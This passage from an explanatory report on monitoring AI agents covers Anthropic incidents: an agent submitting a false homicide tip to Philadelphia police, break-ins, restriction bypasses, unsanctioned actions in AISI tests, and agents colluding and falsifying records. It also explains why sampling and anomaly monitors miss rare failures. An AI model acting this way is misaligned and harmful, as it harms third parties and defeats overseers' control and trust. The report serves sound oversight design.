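Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It considered them much less severe than the break-ins, so they don't contradict the result of the 481-million-transcript scan. But a search that reports only the most severe cases can leave many less severe ones unreported.

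Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On July 18, it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders and submitted a form as if it might have information about a real case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

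Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), so detecting and reporting the tip took 81 days. The tip probably did little harm, but that was because it was marked as spam on the police site, not because of Anthropic's monitors.

This run would have been hard to catch by looking for anomalies. Filling in forms was a normal part of the job, and a submission that ended up in the site's records probably raised no error. A monitor for escapes from a test environment might not have flagged it either, because the agent was supposed to be on the live web.

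Under Partnership on AI's framework, the police tip is a clear case for a check before the action. Nobody can unsend a message to the police, a false one could mislead a murder investigation, and delaying a test does almost no harm. A rule that held every form submission to a live site would have been enough, without the monitor having to check whether the tip was true.

Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (a Ukrainian report whose title means "Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"), writes that Anthropic found the new cases in a review it had begun in July. The company chose a broader measure and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. Removing a tool is a blunt response, but it works immediately. It doesn't cover every case, because the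 cut applies to evaluations and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the behaviour also occurred in internal use.

### Why a sample misses rare failures

Reviewing a random sample is a good way to measure a common failure. If 6% of an agent's runs end in a false claim of success, 1,000 randomly chosen runs will usually give an estimate within about 1.5 percentage points of that. A sample is much worse at finding rare failures:

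```
chance of missing every bad run = (1 − s)^k

s   share of runs that somebody reviews
k   number of bad runs
```

A company that reviews a 5% sample of its runs has a 95% chance of missing a single bad run. If there are seven bad runs, as there were across Anthropic's four incidents, it has a 70% chance of missing them all. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have to review about 35% of its runs.

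Failures can be extremely rare in real logs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from the company's offline monitoring. Attempts to get around a restriction appeared in under 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model), and unauthorized data transfers in under 0.0002%. At two cases per million, a random sample of 10,000 completions has only about a 2% chance of containing at least one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 1.5 million. The true rates could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

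One clean run is weak evidence against even a fairly common failure. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong in one run and about a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong in five. The tester would have needed 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

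A company with a limited budget can divide it according to risk. The judge might review every run that includes a payment, a deletion or an outgoing message, 10% of the runs that use a new tool, and a random 1% of the rest. That 1% is necessary because only it can reveal a common failure in runs that everybody had considered safe.

### Failures that appear only across runs

Some failures don't show in any single run, however carefully someone reads it. Suppose an airline's agent normally sends 2% of refunds to gift cards, and after an update it sends 6%. Any one of these refunds could be what the customer wanted. But over 2,000 refunds, the airline would expect about 40 gift cards and gets 120, far more than chance could explain. The airline would notice this only by counting gift card refunds across runs.

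To find such patterns, a monitor has to group runs by something they share, such as the customer, the recipient of a payment, the website or the version of the agent. It can then compare each group's totals with earlier weeks. Totals per supplier would also reveal coffee orders that each stay under the approval limit but add up to an unusual amount. A high total isn't proof of a mistake, since the company may have opened a new café.

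Sampling individual runs at random is especially bad for examining linked runs together. A 5% sample has a one-in-20 chance of including any particular run, but only a one-in-400 chance of including both runs of a linked pair. It is better to choose a few customers or days at random and keep all of their runs.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many agents coordinated in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and that some falsified records. A single transcript may therefore not be enough to establish what happened.

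### Reading time, storage and privacy

Reviewers' time is usually the scarcest resource in this process. The experts who labelled the Who&When benchmark needed about 27 minutes per run. At that pace, the 450 runs that reach people in the invented service would take about 200 hours a month, more than one full-time job. Those experts had to find the exact faulty step, and deciding whether a run is bad should be quicker. But the benchmark's runs were fairly short, whereas each run in Anthropic's break-ins involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Nobody can read a log that long for every flag, so the judge has to mark the suspicious steps, and the reviewer's decision then depends partly on which steps it marked.

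Text logs take up much less space than screenshots. If each run contains 50,000 tokens, or about 200 kilobytes, a million runs a month produce about 200 gigabytes of text. If the agent works through a screen and each run includes 100 screenshots of half a megabyte each, the same million runs produce about 50 terabytes of images.

Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. A company that deleted transcripts after 30 days could not have found the Philadelphia tip in an investigation two months later, and one that deleted them after 90 days would have lost the record of the January break-in well before August. But full transcripts can contain customers' addresses, payments and complaints, and the longer a company keeps them, the more a leak can expose. They may also contain other organizations' secrets. In its October account, Anthropic withheld many details and the names of most of the organizations,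 partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Outside investigators need access to the same material. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators. A company that expects to need outside investigators should decide in advance who may read customers' data and on what terms.

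One compromise is to delete most full transcripts after a few months and keep a shorter record for longer, listing the time, the tools, the amounts and a coded identifier for each recipient. Staff could still use this record to count gift-card refunds or find every form an agent submitted, but not to read what the agent wrote in the form. The company should therefore keep the full text of high-stakes actions for longer and restrict who can open it.
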